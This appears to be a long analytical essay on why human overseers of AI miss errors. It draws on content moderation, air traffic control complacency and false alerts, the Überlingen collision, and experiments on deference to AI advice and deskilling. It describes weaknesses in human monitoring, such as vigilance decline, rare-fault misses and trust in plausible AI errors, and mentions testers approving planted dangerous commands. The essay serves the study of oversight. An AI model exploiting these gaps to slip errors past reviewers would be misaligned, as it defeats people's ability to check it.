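Repetition raised moderators' belief in true and false headlines by about the same amount. It therefore made them less likely to call a repeated headline false, but didn't clearly reduce their ability to tell true headlines from false ones. This could still harm moderation, because people who review conspiracy theories see the same false claims over and over.

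In a second experiment, with 239 other moderators, some rated the headlines for accuracy the first time they saw them. For them, repetition did not make false headlines more believable. At work, this protection depends on what moderators are checking for. They are already thinking about accuracy when they check whether a claim is false, but may not be when they check the same post for threats or nudity.

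The effect in moderators is small, like the effect other researchers have found for headlines. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with more than 31,000 participants and measured the effect in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely ratings vary.

| Type of study | Effect in standard deviations |
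|---|---|
| All studies, after a correction for publication bias | 0.37 |
| Studies using headlines | 0.17 |
| Participants judged truth at first sight | 0.10, not clearly above zero |

If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.37 means a typical repeated statement seems truer than about 64% of new ones. The figure is about 57% for headlines. In both cases, 50% would mean no effect.

Ye and colleagues cite evidence that the effect persists even when people have an incentive to be accurate. Judging whether a statement is true when first reading it seems to help, but only for people who know something about the subject. The Psychologist describes experiments in which rating the truth of obscure statements, such as one about the twenty-first American president, did not protect people from the effect later. A moderator in Manila who has to judge a rumour about an election in Ohio may also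 know too little about the subject for this to help.

These experiments don't confirm Newton's reporting. A slightly higher rating for a headline is very different from doubting the Holocaust, and Ye and colleagues note that repetition does not reliably make extremely implausible statements more believable. But Lin and colleagues' moderators saw each headline only once before judging it, and the effect can grow with more exposures. Nobody appears to have followed moderators for months to see whether their beliefs about the material change.

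### Belief, numbness or speed

Changed beliefs can explain only some kinds of mistakes. A moderator who doubts that a shooting took place might leave up a post that calls it a hoax, but would still recognize a video of a beheading.

Numbness could affect more decisions. Several people interviewed by Abdelkadir and colleagues described it. One said that a person in a road crash began to seem "just funny, it's not real", and called this a coping mechanism. Another said he became a different person at work. An image might have to be more shocking before a numb moderator removes it. But she can still apply a clear rule, such as a ban on showing dead bodies, and may do so more consistently than a colleague in distress. Numbness is likely to do the most harm where the rules require moderators to judge how severe something is.

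Speed pressure can cause mistakes without changing the moderator, since even a calm, sceptical and conscientious person can miss the second half of a video when rushed. It is therefore probably the best explanation of most ordinary mistakes, though this is a judgement based on how the work is organized. None of the surveys counted wrong decisions, and Lin and colleagues tested judgements about headlines rather than real moderation.

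The three explanations predict different patterns of mistakes, which an employer could look for by planting posts with known answers in the queue.

| Cause | Where mistakes should be most common | Likely effect of more time per post |
|---|---|---|
| Changed beliefs | Claims the moderator has seen often | Little change |
| Numbness | Graphic posts that call for a judgement of severity | Little change |
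| Speed pressure | Long or complicated posts on any subject | Fewer mistakes |

The causes can also work together. A moderator under time pressure has less opportunity to ask whether a claim is true, the habit that seems to protect people from the illusory truth effect.

### How far AI overseers resemble moderators

Most AI overseers see far less disturbing material than moderators do. Someone who approves a coding agent's commands doesn't have to look at child abuse, so we can't infer much about such workers' mental health from moderators' rates of depression and PTSD. Those rates are more relevant to OpenAI's reviewers, who read conversations about planned violence, and to testers who try to make a model produce horrific content. But a company could impose quotas on people who review any kind of AI output, and ignore their complaints, as has happened to moderators.

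Moderators' experience may be less useful for predicting how AI changes an overseer's beliefs. Users write posts for one another, and a post stays the same whatever the moderator thinks of it. A chatbot can answer an overseer's objections, rephrase an unconvincing claim and produce new arguments for it. Developers may also train a model on reviewers' approval, so later versions produce more of what reviewers found convincing. Lin and colleagues' headlines didn't adapt to readers in either way, so their small effect doesn't show that an overseer who talks with a model for months would be equally hard to influence.

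## Air traffic control: complacency about automation that usually works

A rested, well-treated overseer can still miss faults, because a system that nearly always works gives people little reason to keep checking it. Psychologists have studied this mostly in aviation, where people have worked with automation for decades. Air traffic controllers are a useful comparison for AI overseers because some of their tools scan for dangers that controllers could also spot themselves.

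### What controllers do

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart. In the airspace the Zurich control centre managed in 2002, this normally meant at least five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German air accident investigation agency BFU, describes how two controllers in Zurich shared the work. One told pilots where to fly. The other compared flight plans and warned the first if two aircraft might come too close where their routes crossed.

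Software does much of the routine work, such as matching each aircraft on the radar screen to its flight plan, and also raises conflict alerts. Zurich's system displayed an alert about two minutes before two aircraft would come too close, and played a single spoken warning once they were within 6.5 nautical miles of each other. Conflict prediction covers a longer period, sometimes as much as 20 minutes, so controllers can keep aircraft apart with small, early changes. Large aircraft also carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which works without help from the ground and gives pilots instructions to climb or descend when a crash seems close.

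Conflict prediction is closer to AI oversight than conflict alerts are, because the controller, like an AI overseer, has to check the machine's work, in this case by deciding whether to accept the tool's prediction that two aircraft will pass safely. Conflict alerts are mostly a check on the controller's own work.

### When a check is worth the time

Complacency, or checking a system less than its risk of error warrants, usually comes from how people divide their attention. A controller who spends ten seconds confirming that two aircraft are on safe paths can't spend those seconds on a third, and rechecking a reliable tool's result rarely finds an error.

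A check is worth making if

chance that the tool is wrong × chance of catching the error × harm avoided > cost of the check.

Suppose a tool labels pairs of aircraft as safe, checking a pair takes ten seconds, and checks catch 80% of the tool's errors. The table shows how much checking it takes to catch one error.

| How often the tool is wrong | Pairs checked per error caught | Time spent per error caught |
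|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 125 | 21 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,250 | 3.5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12,500 | 35 hours |

Thirty-five hours of work is well worth it to prevent a collision, but it may not be worth it to catch an error that the pilots or another controller would have corrected anyway, especially if the work takes attention away from aircraft that need it. So a person who rarely checks a good tool is not necessarily complacent.

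People can easily overestimate how good a tool is. A tool that is wrong about one pair in 100 has about a 5% chance of getting 300 pairs in a row right, and a controller who saw such a run would probably think the tool almost perfect. If a tool were wrong once in 10,000 pairs, a controller who checked only half of them would see no ill effects in most weeks, so she would learn little about the risk of skipping checks.

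Hallsworth mentions a related "contracting paradox", in which more accurate AI costs more to supervise. This could happen, for example, if an employer paid a bonus for each error caught. Based on the table, a bonus that covered the time spent looking would need to equal 21 minutes' pay for the worst tool and 35 hours' pay for the best.

### When reliable automation fails

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to step in when the routine missed one. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched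 between high and low every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability detected about a third of its failures, while those whose automation varied in reliability detected about four-fifths. When participants had no other tasks, they caught most failures however reliable the automation was, which suggests that complacency depends on having other work that competes for attention.

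Trust alone doesn't easily explain this result, because some of the participants with constant automation had a routine that was always poor and gave them no good reason to trust it. Perhaps people settle into a pattern of looking when a tool's quality stays the same, and changes in quality disrupt that pattern. If so, an AI system that makes mistakes at a steady rate might encourage complacency even among overseers who have a low opinion of it.

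Professional controllers are also vulnerable to complacency. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers in a simulation of "Free Flight", a plan to let pilots choose more of their own routes. When an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft worked reliably, it improved the controllers' performance and made their work less demanding. In a second experiment, the aid was imperfect, and the controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict without it.

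Such aids can be worth using even if they make controllers complacent. Suppose that controllers working alone catch 90% of conflicts. With an aid, they catch every conflict it flags but only half of those it misses. If the aid flags 99% of conflicts, they catch 99 + 0.5 = 99.5%, so complacent controllers with the aid are safer than alert controllers without it. The aid helps overall as long as it flags more than 80% of conflicts.

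The calculation is less reassuring for AI oversight, because companies often assign an overseer specifically to catch the system's errors, and in this example people miss half of them. A low total number of errors would show that the system is good, but would be very little evidence of whether the overseer adds anything.

*Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) reports another experiment in which controllers performed significantly worse when their automation was imperfect. They felt more confident about working without it when it was imperfect than when it was reliable, so they seem to have noticed its weaknesses without fully making up for them.

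### Long watches and rare faults

Attention can also decline when watching is a person's only job. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments inspired by the lapses of wartime radar operators. Participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step every second, and pressed a key when it occasionally jumped two steps. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement. It largely disappeared when Mackworth told participants whether they had caught each jump. A workplace that gives overseers no feedback could therefore weaken their attention as well as their hope of achieving anything.

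Participants in the study by Parasuraman and colleagues did well when monitoring was their only task, which seems to conflict with Mackworth's results. They probably did better because their sessions were shorter and failures were more frequent. Serious faults are rare in most oversight of AI, which makes it closer to Mackworth's dial in that respect.

People miss rare targets more often than common ones, even when they haven't been watching for long. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Later work suggested that most of the increase came from people needing more evidence before they reported a target.

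A higher threshold is partly reasonable when faults are rare. Suppose a reviewer thinks a missed fault and a false alarm are equally bad. If half the items are faulty, she should flag an item whenever what she sees is more likely to come from a faulty item than from a sound one. If one in 100 is faulty, sound items outnumber faulty ones by 99 to 1, so she should flag an item only when what she sees is at least 99 times as likely to come from a faulty item as from a sound one. This minimizes her total mistakes but lets many faults through. If missing a fault is 99 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the greater harm offsets the rarity, and she should flag items as readily as in the first case. A manager who scolds overseers for false alarms gives them a reason to flag less readily than that.

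In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that people in a laboratory missed few rare targets when they could correct their last answer, which suggests that many had pressed the "nothing there" key too quickly. But professionals doing careful work also miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2013 study, radiologists missed about 30% of the cancers in a set of breast scans mixed into a clinic's normal work, where cancer is rare. Radiologists who read the same set in a laboratory, where half of the scans showed cancer, missed about 12%.

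Anthropic's testers encountered only one planted dangerous command in a session. That rarity could explain why they approved some of the commands, and the vigilance decrement could explain some of the fall in refusals.

### False alerts in real control centres

Psychologists distinguish compliance, which means responding when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means relaxing when it is silent. *Changing approaches to ATM warning and alert systems*, from the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, lists failures of both kinds among the hazards of a monitoring tool that raises too many false alerts. A controller might ignore an accurate alert, or rely on the tool so heavily that she overlooks a problem it has not flagged. Too much reliance is complacency, while too little compliance is the "cry wolf" effect, which resembles the alert fatigue that security analysts complain about.

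Controllers receive many false alerts but seem to cope well with them. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, analysed radar data from 495 conflict alerts at American control centres. They found that 45% of the alerts were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58%. Controllers at centres with more false alerts responded to fewer alerts overall, but Wickens and colleagues found no evidence that they missed more true alerts or reacted to them more slowly. Both would be expected if controllers had learned from false alerts to ignore the system. A conference version of the analysis, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), covered five facilities and found that aircraft came too close no more often where more alerts were false.

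Controllers often changed an aircraft's course before the alert came. They could watch the traffic themselves, so they didn't need the alert to notice danger and could easily recognize a false one. However, when the paths of two aircraft were hard to picture, controllers relied on the system more but complied with its alerts less.

Five facilities are too few to rule out a modest cry-wolf effect, and they could have differed in other ways, such as how experienced their controllers were. The alarm was also fairly good. More than half of its alerts were true, whereas almost none were at the large security centre that Ndichu and colleagues cite, and people can stay alert to an alarm that is right half the time but lose interest in one that is almost never right. AI overseers who see only what the software flags, as OpenAI's reviewers mostly do, also depend on the alarm more than controllers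 do.

Other researchers worry more about false alerts, but their evidence is less direct. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of warnings about aircraft flying too low were unnecessary at American centres handling aircraft in mid-flight. They warn that needless alerts can make people less sensitive to alerts in general. But they based their estimates partly on how often and when controllers responded, so they might have counted a true alert as unnecessary if a jaded controller ignored it.

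In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms*, Diack, Blundell and Li (2024) studied a control system in West Africa that raised 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, or about one a day. They suggest that controllers may start to disregard frequent false alerts when these share a sound with other alarms. This is plausible because a controller can't tell from the sound whether an alarm is the kind that is usually false. A company could create the same problem by sending overseers of AI the same notification for a formatting error as for a dangerous action.

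### Does a miss prove complacency?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missed faults don't prove an operator is complacent, because even someone who divides attention as well as possible will miss some. An operator who has to watch ten displays might look at each for six seconds a minute. A 20-second warning on one display will often come and go while she is correctly looking at the other nine. To show that she is complacent, researchers would have to work out how often she should look at each display and find that she looks less often.

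Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel objected in 2004 that the word "complacency" only renames what it is supposed to explain. An investigator sees that an operator missed something, calls the operator complacent, and then cites complacency as the reason for the miss. The label also shifts the blame from whoever designed the job to the person doing it.

The best reply to Moray and Inagaki is to measure where people look and what they check. Metzger and Parasuraman tracked controllers' eyes and found that those who missed the conflict while using the aid had looked at the radar less. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues in Berlin had people run a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. They listed the readings needed to confirm each diagnosis, then counted how many of those readings the participants opened. Participants generally opened too few. Those whose training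 had included failures of the aid opened more, but still not all the readings they needed. This method meets much of Moray and Inagaki's demand because it compares what people did with what the task required.

Eye movements alone are a weaker measure, since people can look at something without taking it in. *Visual Search Performance During Simulated Radar Observation With and Without a Sweepline*, an older American experiment, found no relationship between how much people scanned a simulated radar screen and how well they performed. There is good evidence that some operators check too little, but the number of faults an overseer missed is poor evidence that she is one of them. Companies that oversee AI could more easily collect better evidence, because their software can record which files and messages an overseer opened before approving something. These records still would not reveal an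 overseer who opened the right file, saw the problem and deferred to the AI.

### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo Boeing collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. A lone controller at the Zurich centre was handling both aircraft on a quiet night and failed to notice in time that they were at the same height and heading towards each other. BFU's report points mostly to causes other than complacency.

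Two controllers were on duty, but one had gone to rest about 20 minutes earlier. This was unofficial but normal on quiet nights, and managers had tolerated it for years. The remaining controller had to do both jobs and part of the supervisor's. Then a delayed Airbus needed guidance to a nearby airport, which he had to give from a second workstation with a different radio frequency and map scale.

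Technicians were also changing the computer systems that night. They had switched the radar to a backup mode that removed the visual conflict alert, and nobody had told the controller that the alert was gone. They had also turned off the direct telephone lines to other centres. The backup telephone system did not work when he tried to call the airport, which took up more of his time.

| Time before the collision | Event |
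|---|---|
| About 2 minutes 30 seconds | The visual alert would have appeared if it had been working |
| 1 minute 56 seconds | Controllers in Karlsruhe, who had seen the danger, made the first of 11 failed calls to Zurich |
| 1 minute 43 seconds | Last moment for a normal instruction that would have kept the aircraft properly separated |
| 43 seconds | The Zurich controller began to tell the Russian crew to descend |
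| 36 seconds | TCAS told the Boeing's crew to descend |
| 32 seconds | Zurich's spoken alert sounded, but nobody heard it |

The Russian crew would have been safer relying more on automation. They received a TCAS instruction to climb but obeyed the controller and descended, as the Boeing was also doing. BFU describes simulations showing that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. The Russian airline's operations manual gave controllers' instructions priority over TCAS.

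The controller could have been complacent about the visual alert. He did not know it was off, so he may have paid less attention to the upper airspace because he expected a warning. But he was also guiding the Airbus, which the centre's manual said required his full attention. Neither controller had read the notices about the technical work, though their schedule allowed time for it. BFU considers this fairly unimportant because the notices did not explain what equipment would be missing.

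One way to separate complacency from other causes is to imagine replacing the person with someone who trusts nothing. A deeply suspicious controller might have glanced back at the two aircraft in time, but he would still have had two workstations, a broken telephone and no colleague. The visual alert would have given him almost two more minutes to act. BFU concludes that the controller could not do all his tasks safely, and lists management's failure to keep workstations staffed at night among the causes.

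If anyone had grown too comfortable, it was probably the managers. Leaving one person on duty saved effort every night and almost never seemed to cause harm, just like skipping checks on a reliable tool. They had also had a warning in May 2001, when the same controller, again working without a second controller to watch the traffic, let two aircraft come too close. The company held a 30-minute discussion with him and added a distance scale to the radar screens, but the scale was also missing on the night of the collision.

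Other people in the control room could have helped. A technical expert and an extra system manager were there, but the controller did not know what their jobs were. At least one assistant sensed that the controller was annoyed with the technicians but did not act on it. Assistants told BFU that they avoided judging how controllers worked because some controllers thought this overstepped their role. The same could happen with AI if a company puts several people near a system and lets each of them assume that someone else is checking it.

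### Trusting the tool and giving up on it

A complacent controller and a helpless one can look the same from outside because both check very little. The complacent one trusts the tool, while the helpless one may think it is often wrong but see no point in intervening.

Suppose that catching and fixing an error is worth 1,000 points to each of them and that a check costs 2 points.

| | Chance that the tool is wrong | Chance that intervening works | Value of a check |
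|---|---|---|---|
| Complacent controller | 0.1% | 90% | 0.9 points |
| Helpless controller | 2% | 4.5% | 0.9 points |

Neither checks. Both then learn that the tool has failed badly and raise their estimate of the chance that it is wrong to 4%. A check is now worth 36 points to the complacent controller, who starts checking again, but only 1.8 points to the helpless one, who still doesn't. She would respond to evidence that intervening works. If she came to believe that it works 90% of the time, a check would be worth 18 points to her even at her original estimate of 2%. The same evidence would change nothing for the complacent controller, who already believed this.

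A complacent controller who happens to notice a fault will probably be surprised and act at once, but a helpless one may let it pass. Showing staff more examples of a system's mistakes is therefore a sensible way to reduce complacency, but it could make helpless staff feel more helpless if the examples include reported faults that nobody fixed.

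## Admiration: deferring to a system thought to be better

An overseer who defers to an AI checks its work and may see something wrong, but decides that the system's judgment is probably better than their own. Suppose an AI's summary of a contract misstates the notice period. A reviewer who reads the notice clause, has doubts and approves the summary anyway because the AI is usually right about contracts is deferring to it, whereas one who never reads the clause is complacent. Getting reviewers to read more would help with complacency but not with deference.

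### How far people follow advice

Psychologists measure reliance on advice by asking people for an estimate, giving them advice and asking again. The weight of advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

The weight a person gives to advice ranges from 0, if they ignore it, to 1, if they adopt it completely. A person who first guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, hears the advice "163" and settles on 152 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, which gives it a weight of 0.45.

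Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph and gave them all the same advice, which was one pound off the truth. Those who believed the advice came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way toward it on average, compared with 30% for those who believed it came from other people. The same preference appeared when people forecast the popularity of songs (37% against 21%) and romantic attraction (38% against 26%). The 119 researchers asked to predict the attraction result expected the opposite on average.

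A difference of this size could decide whether a reviewer flags a fault. Suppose she flags any output she thinks is more than 60% likely to be faulty. She is 80% sure that one output is faulty, but the system's estimate is 20%. If she averages the two and gives the system's estimate a weight of 0.30, she ends up 62% sure and flags the output. With a weight of 0.45, she ends up 53% sure and doesn't flag it, although the evidence is the same.

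People can be right to rely more on an algorithm than on a person. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues offered people either one person's guess or an algorithm's estimate based on 314 people's guesses. To be as accurate as possible, people should have given the single guess a weight of about 0.5 and the algorithm a weight of 1. They gave them weights of 0.24 and 0.34, so they relied more on the algorithm than on the person, but less than they should have.

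People also favour their own judgement. When participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus, 88% chose the algorithm's over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. American national security professionals gave little weight to any advice, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants.

### Trust after a visible mistake

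Earlier research had found the opposite tendency, known as algorithm aversion. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people could earn money from accurate forecasts, for example of how well business students would do. They bet on either a statistical model or a person, usually themselves. The model was more accurate in every study, but people who had watched it make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even though 83% of those who saw both the model and a person forecast saw the model do better. Watching the model make mistakes lowered people's confidence in it, but watching a person make larger ones had no consistent effect on their confidence in the person.

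The two findings are fairly consistent, because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm fail. Overseers spend their days looking for a system's mistakes, which might make them trust it too little. But only mistakes they recognize can lower their trust, so they may keep trusting a system whose errors look plausible.

Newer reviews find that people's attitudes to AI depend on the task. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes an analysis of 163 studies, which found that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a person and the task does not require attention to someone's individual circumstances. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from consumer research and found that people were slightly averse to AI on average, though this varied with the context. Neither review is about people whose job is to correct an AI, and what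 people say about AI does not always predict whether they correct it.

### Greek teachers and harsh grades

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this on 1,339 working teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's answers to an exercise in a suitable subject and a grade of 5 out of 10. A checklist marked each of the five parts as correct or incorrect, so the teacher could easily see that the grade was wrong. The teacher then gave a new grade.

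The researchers randomly varied whether they attributed the 5 to a colleague or to an AI grading system, and whether it was too harsh or too lenient. The work deserved an 8 in the harsh version, where four parts were correct, and a 2 in the lenient version, where only one was. They measured how far the teacher's grade was from the deserved grade, which would be 3 points for a teacher who left the 5 alone.

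| | Average error when a colleague gave the 5 | Average error when an AI gave the 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (deserved 8) | 1.39 points | 1.59 points |
| Too lenient (deserved 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers removed about 54% of the harsh error on average when they thought a colleague had made it, but 47% when they thought an AI had. The paper's main estimate, from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between teachers, is that the AI label made the remaining error 22% larger, with a plausible range of roughly 8% to 36%. The simple averages in the table differ by 14%.

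For lenient grades, the label made no clear difference. But teachers left larger errors in lenient grades than in harsh ones, whatever the label, so they weren't necessarily good at catching lenient grades from an AI.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness made the AI seem competent. As Megalokonomou put it in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The team calculates that teachers' opinions of the grader's ability account for about 73% of the label's effect.

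This explanation is doubtful, because teachers rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both versions, though the gap was smaller in the harsh one. The 73% is the product of the label's effect on opinions of the grader and the relationship between those opinions and errors. It would also be positive if the AI label lowered teachers' opinions and lower opinions went with larger errors, which is nearly the reverse of the suggested explanation. Teachers also gave their opinions after choosing a grade, so some may have been justifying their choice.

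Whatever the cause, these teachers deferred to the AI without needing to admire it. Most were lukewarm about letting AI grade at all. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. The label's effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but the differences between groups were uncertain.

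Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In their experiments, 1,372 people solved reasoning problems, and those who trusted AI more surrendered more.

The teacher experiment is unusually good evidence of deference because the checklist made the fault easy to see. Some teachers may still have skimmed the checklist, but random assignment should have put about as many careless teachers in each group. The experiment can't rule out that the AI label itself made teachers read less closely. Each teacher also graded only one exercise, and no real student's grade depended on it.

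### Confident programmers and hidden faults

People can also keep checking, feel sure of their work and still miss most faults. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automated checks in two others, and passed the checks but contained a hidden fault in the remaining two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

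Participants fixed 28% of the hidden faults in the first three tasks. After seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed 51% in the last three. Their average confidence in their solutions barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 on a five-point scale. In 79% of the cases where they missed a hidden fault, they rated their confidence as 4 or 5.

Dissanayake and colleagues also traced how far participants got in each of the 71 usable attempts at a task with a hidden fault.

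| What the participant did | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Checked the code beyond the required test | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognized the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more faults in other ways. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

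Deference in the strict sense probably explains few of these failures. The most likely cases are the five in which participants produced evidence of the fault but did not recognize it, though they may have misunderstood the evidence rather than deferred to the agent. Most of those who missed a fault relied on evidence that could not have revealed it, and some asked the agent to do the checking.

Low morale is an even less likely explanation. The study did not measure morale, but participants chose to do extra checks in 92% of attempts and could immediately correct any fault they found. In the second half, they checked about as often as before, but their checks were better targeted. Skill also helped, with advanced programmers fixing 57% of the hidden faults and beginners 17%, though one group had only seven people and the other six.

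A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence. If it holds up, the loss of trust that Dietvorst and colleagues observed may fade quickly once people see the machine succeed again.

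### Responsibility when the AI narrows the choice

Overseers might also defer because they feel the AI shares responsibility for the result. In *Don't blame me*, 274 people watched a simulated delivery drone go through ten emergencies. Each time, they saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to choose one. An AI greyed out actions it classified as unsafe, which left each participant with six, four, two or one available. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

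Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than the others, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with six. Narrowing the choice made participants more accurate only when it left them one action. An employer who wants the AI's full benefit in such a job would therefore have to give up the overseer's feeling of responsibility, which is one reason for having an overseer.

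Participants who had a choice saw responsibility as shared between themselves, the AI and its developer. The paper warns that overseers who treat an AI as a moral agent may wrongly assume that its recommendations already take ethics into account. An overseer who believed this would have less reason to act on her own misgivings, though the experiment did not test that effect. Participants rejected every action in under 2% of decisions, but rejecting everything could not save the drone, so the low rate is not a sign of deference.

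### When deferring is right

An overseer should usually defer if the system is right more often than she is on the cases where they disagree. Their overall scores aren't enough to determine this. Suppose an AI and a reviewer each judge whether 1,000 messages are harmful. The AI judges 900 correctly and the reviewer 800.

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 720 | 180 |
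| **AI wrong** | 80 | 20 |

The reviewer and the AI disagree about 260 messages, and the AI is right about 180 of them. If the reviewer overrode the AI in all 260 cases, the number of correct decisions would fall from 900 to 800.

But she is also right about 80 of the AI's 100 mistakes. Suppose 60 of their disagreements involve slang she knows well, and she is right about 50 of these. If she overrides the AI only on slang, she corrects 50 mistakes and introduces 10, so the total rises to 940, even though her own score is lower than the AI's.

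The reviewer can help only because she and the AI make different mistakes. If she made all 100 of the AI's mistakes and another 100 of her own, she would still score 800, but the AI would be right whenever they disagreed, so she could not correct any of its mistakes.

Even when she accepts that the AI is probably right, she should sometimes report her doubt. In the 200 disagreements that don't involve slang, she is right only 15% of the time, but a message with a 15% chance of being harmful is still worth flagging if missing a harmful message would be ten times as bad as a false alarm.

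Researchers have achieved this kind of improvement with real reviewers. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes a system that sent people only the items on which an AI was less confident. People were less accurate than the AI overall, but on these items they were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Combining the AI's confident answers with people's answers to the rest was more accurate than using the AI alone. The method depends on how well the AI's confidence indicates whether it is right. In *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity Improves AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Steyvers (2025) compared AI advisers that were all 66% accurate. When an adviser's confidence tracked its accuracy more closely, the person and adviser together were more likely to outperform either alone.

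This benefit is harder to get when reviewers see the AI's answer before giving their own. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 items on which an AI had low confidence. One form of AI assistance raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on items the AI got right. On items the AI got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and could have been due to chance. When people saw the AI's output directly, they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

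In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks relevant to AI safety. With AI assistance, people corrected the AI's mistakes less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. A manager who tracked only accuracy would think the assistance had improved oversight and miss the drop in corrections.

People can also defer too little. In a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, summarized in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people working with AI did better than people alone when the people were better than the AI. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, so people must have been overriding correct answers. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave too little weight to an AI's predictions,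 and that seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of what they already knew. If a radiologist and an AI both react to the same shadow on a scan, their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate signs of disease would be.

The same overseer could therefore defer too much when the AI is wrong and too little when it is right. Telling her to trust it more in general, or to trust it less, would fix one problem and worsen the other.

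### Loss of skill

An overseer's judgement may also get worse as the AI takes over the work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people need to practise a task to stay able to oversee it, and that AI now does the work they would have practised on. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may lose the ability to notice what a draft is missing. One person told Dissanayake and colleagues that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because they generated everything with AI.

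The best-known evidence comes from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They compared examinations done without the AI before and after its introduction. According to Digital Health's *AI assistance may lead to loss of skills in health professionals*, there were 795 before and 648 after, by 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 examinations. The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network gives the plausible range for the fall as 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

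The fall may have happened because the doctors had got used to the AI's help and looked less carefully, rather than because they had lost skill. The comparison covered only a few months, which seems a short time for such experienced doctors to forget how to recognize an adenoma. The ASCO Post reports that doctors who used the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the 28.4% from before it arrived. Perhaps the AI only partly made up for the doctors' decline, or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The study was observational, so it can't separate these explanations.

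### Whether a widening gap makes overseers feel superfluous

An overseer whose skills stay the same can also fall behind as the systems improve. The World Economic Forum article reports that experts with PhDs correctly answer about 65% of a set of doctoral-level science questions. On the same questions, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored at best 39% in late 2023, and the leading model in 2026 scores about 94%.

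If the expert's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, then in disagreements where one of them is right, the expert would have been right about 74% of the time with the 2023 model but would be right only about 11% of the time with the 2026 model. If the same questions are hard for both, the second figure would be even lower. But checking an answer can be easier than producing one, so exam scores may understate what the expert could contribute as an overseer.

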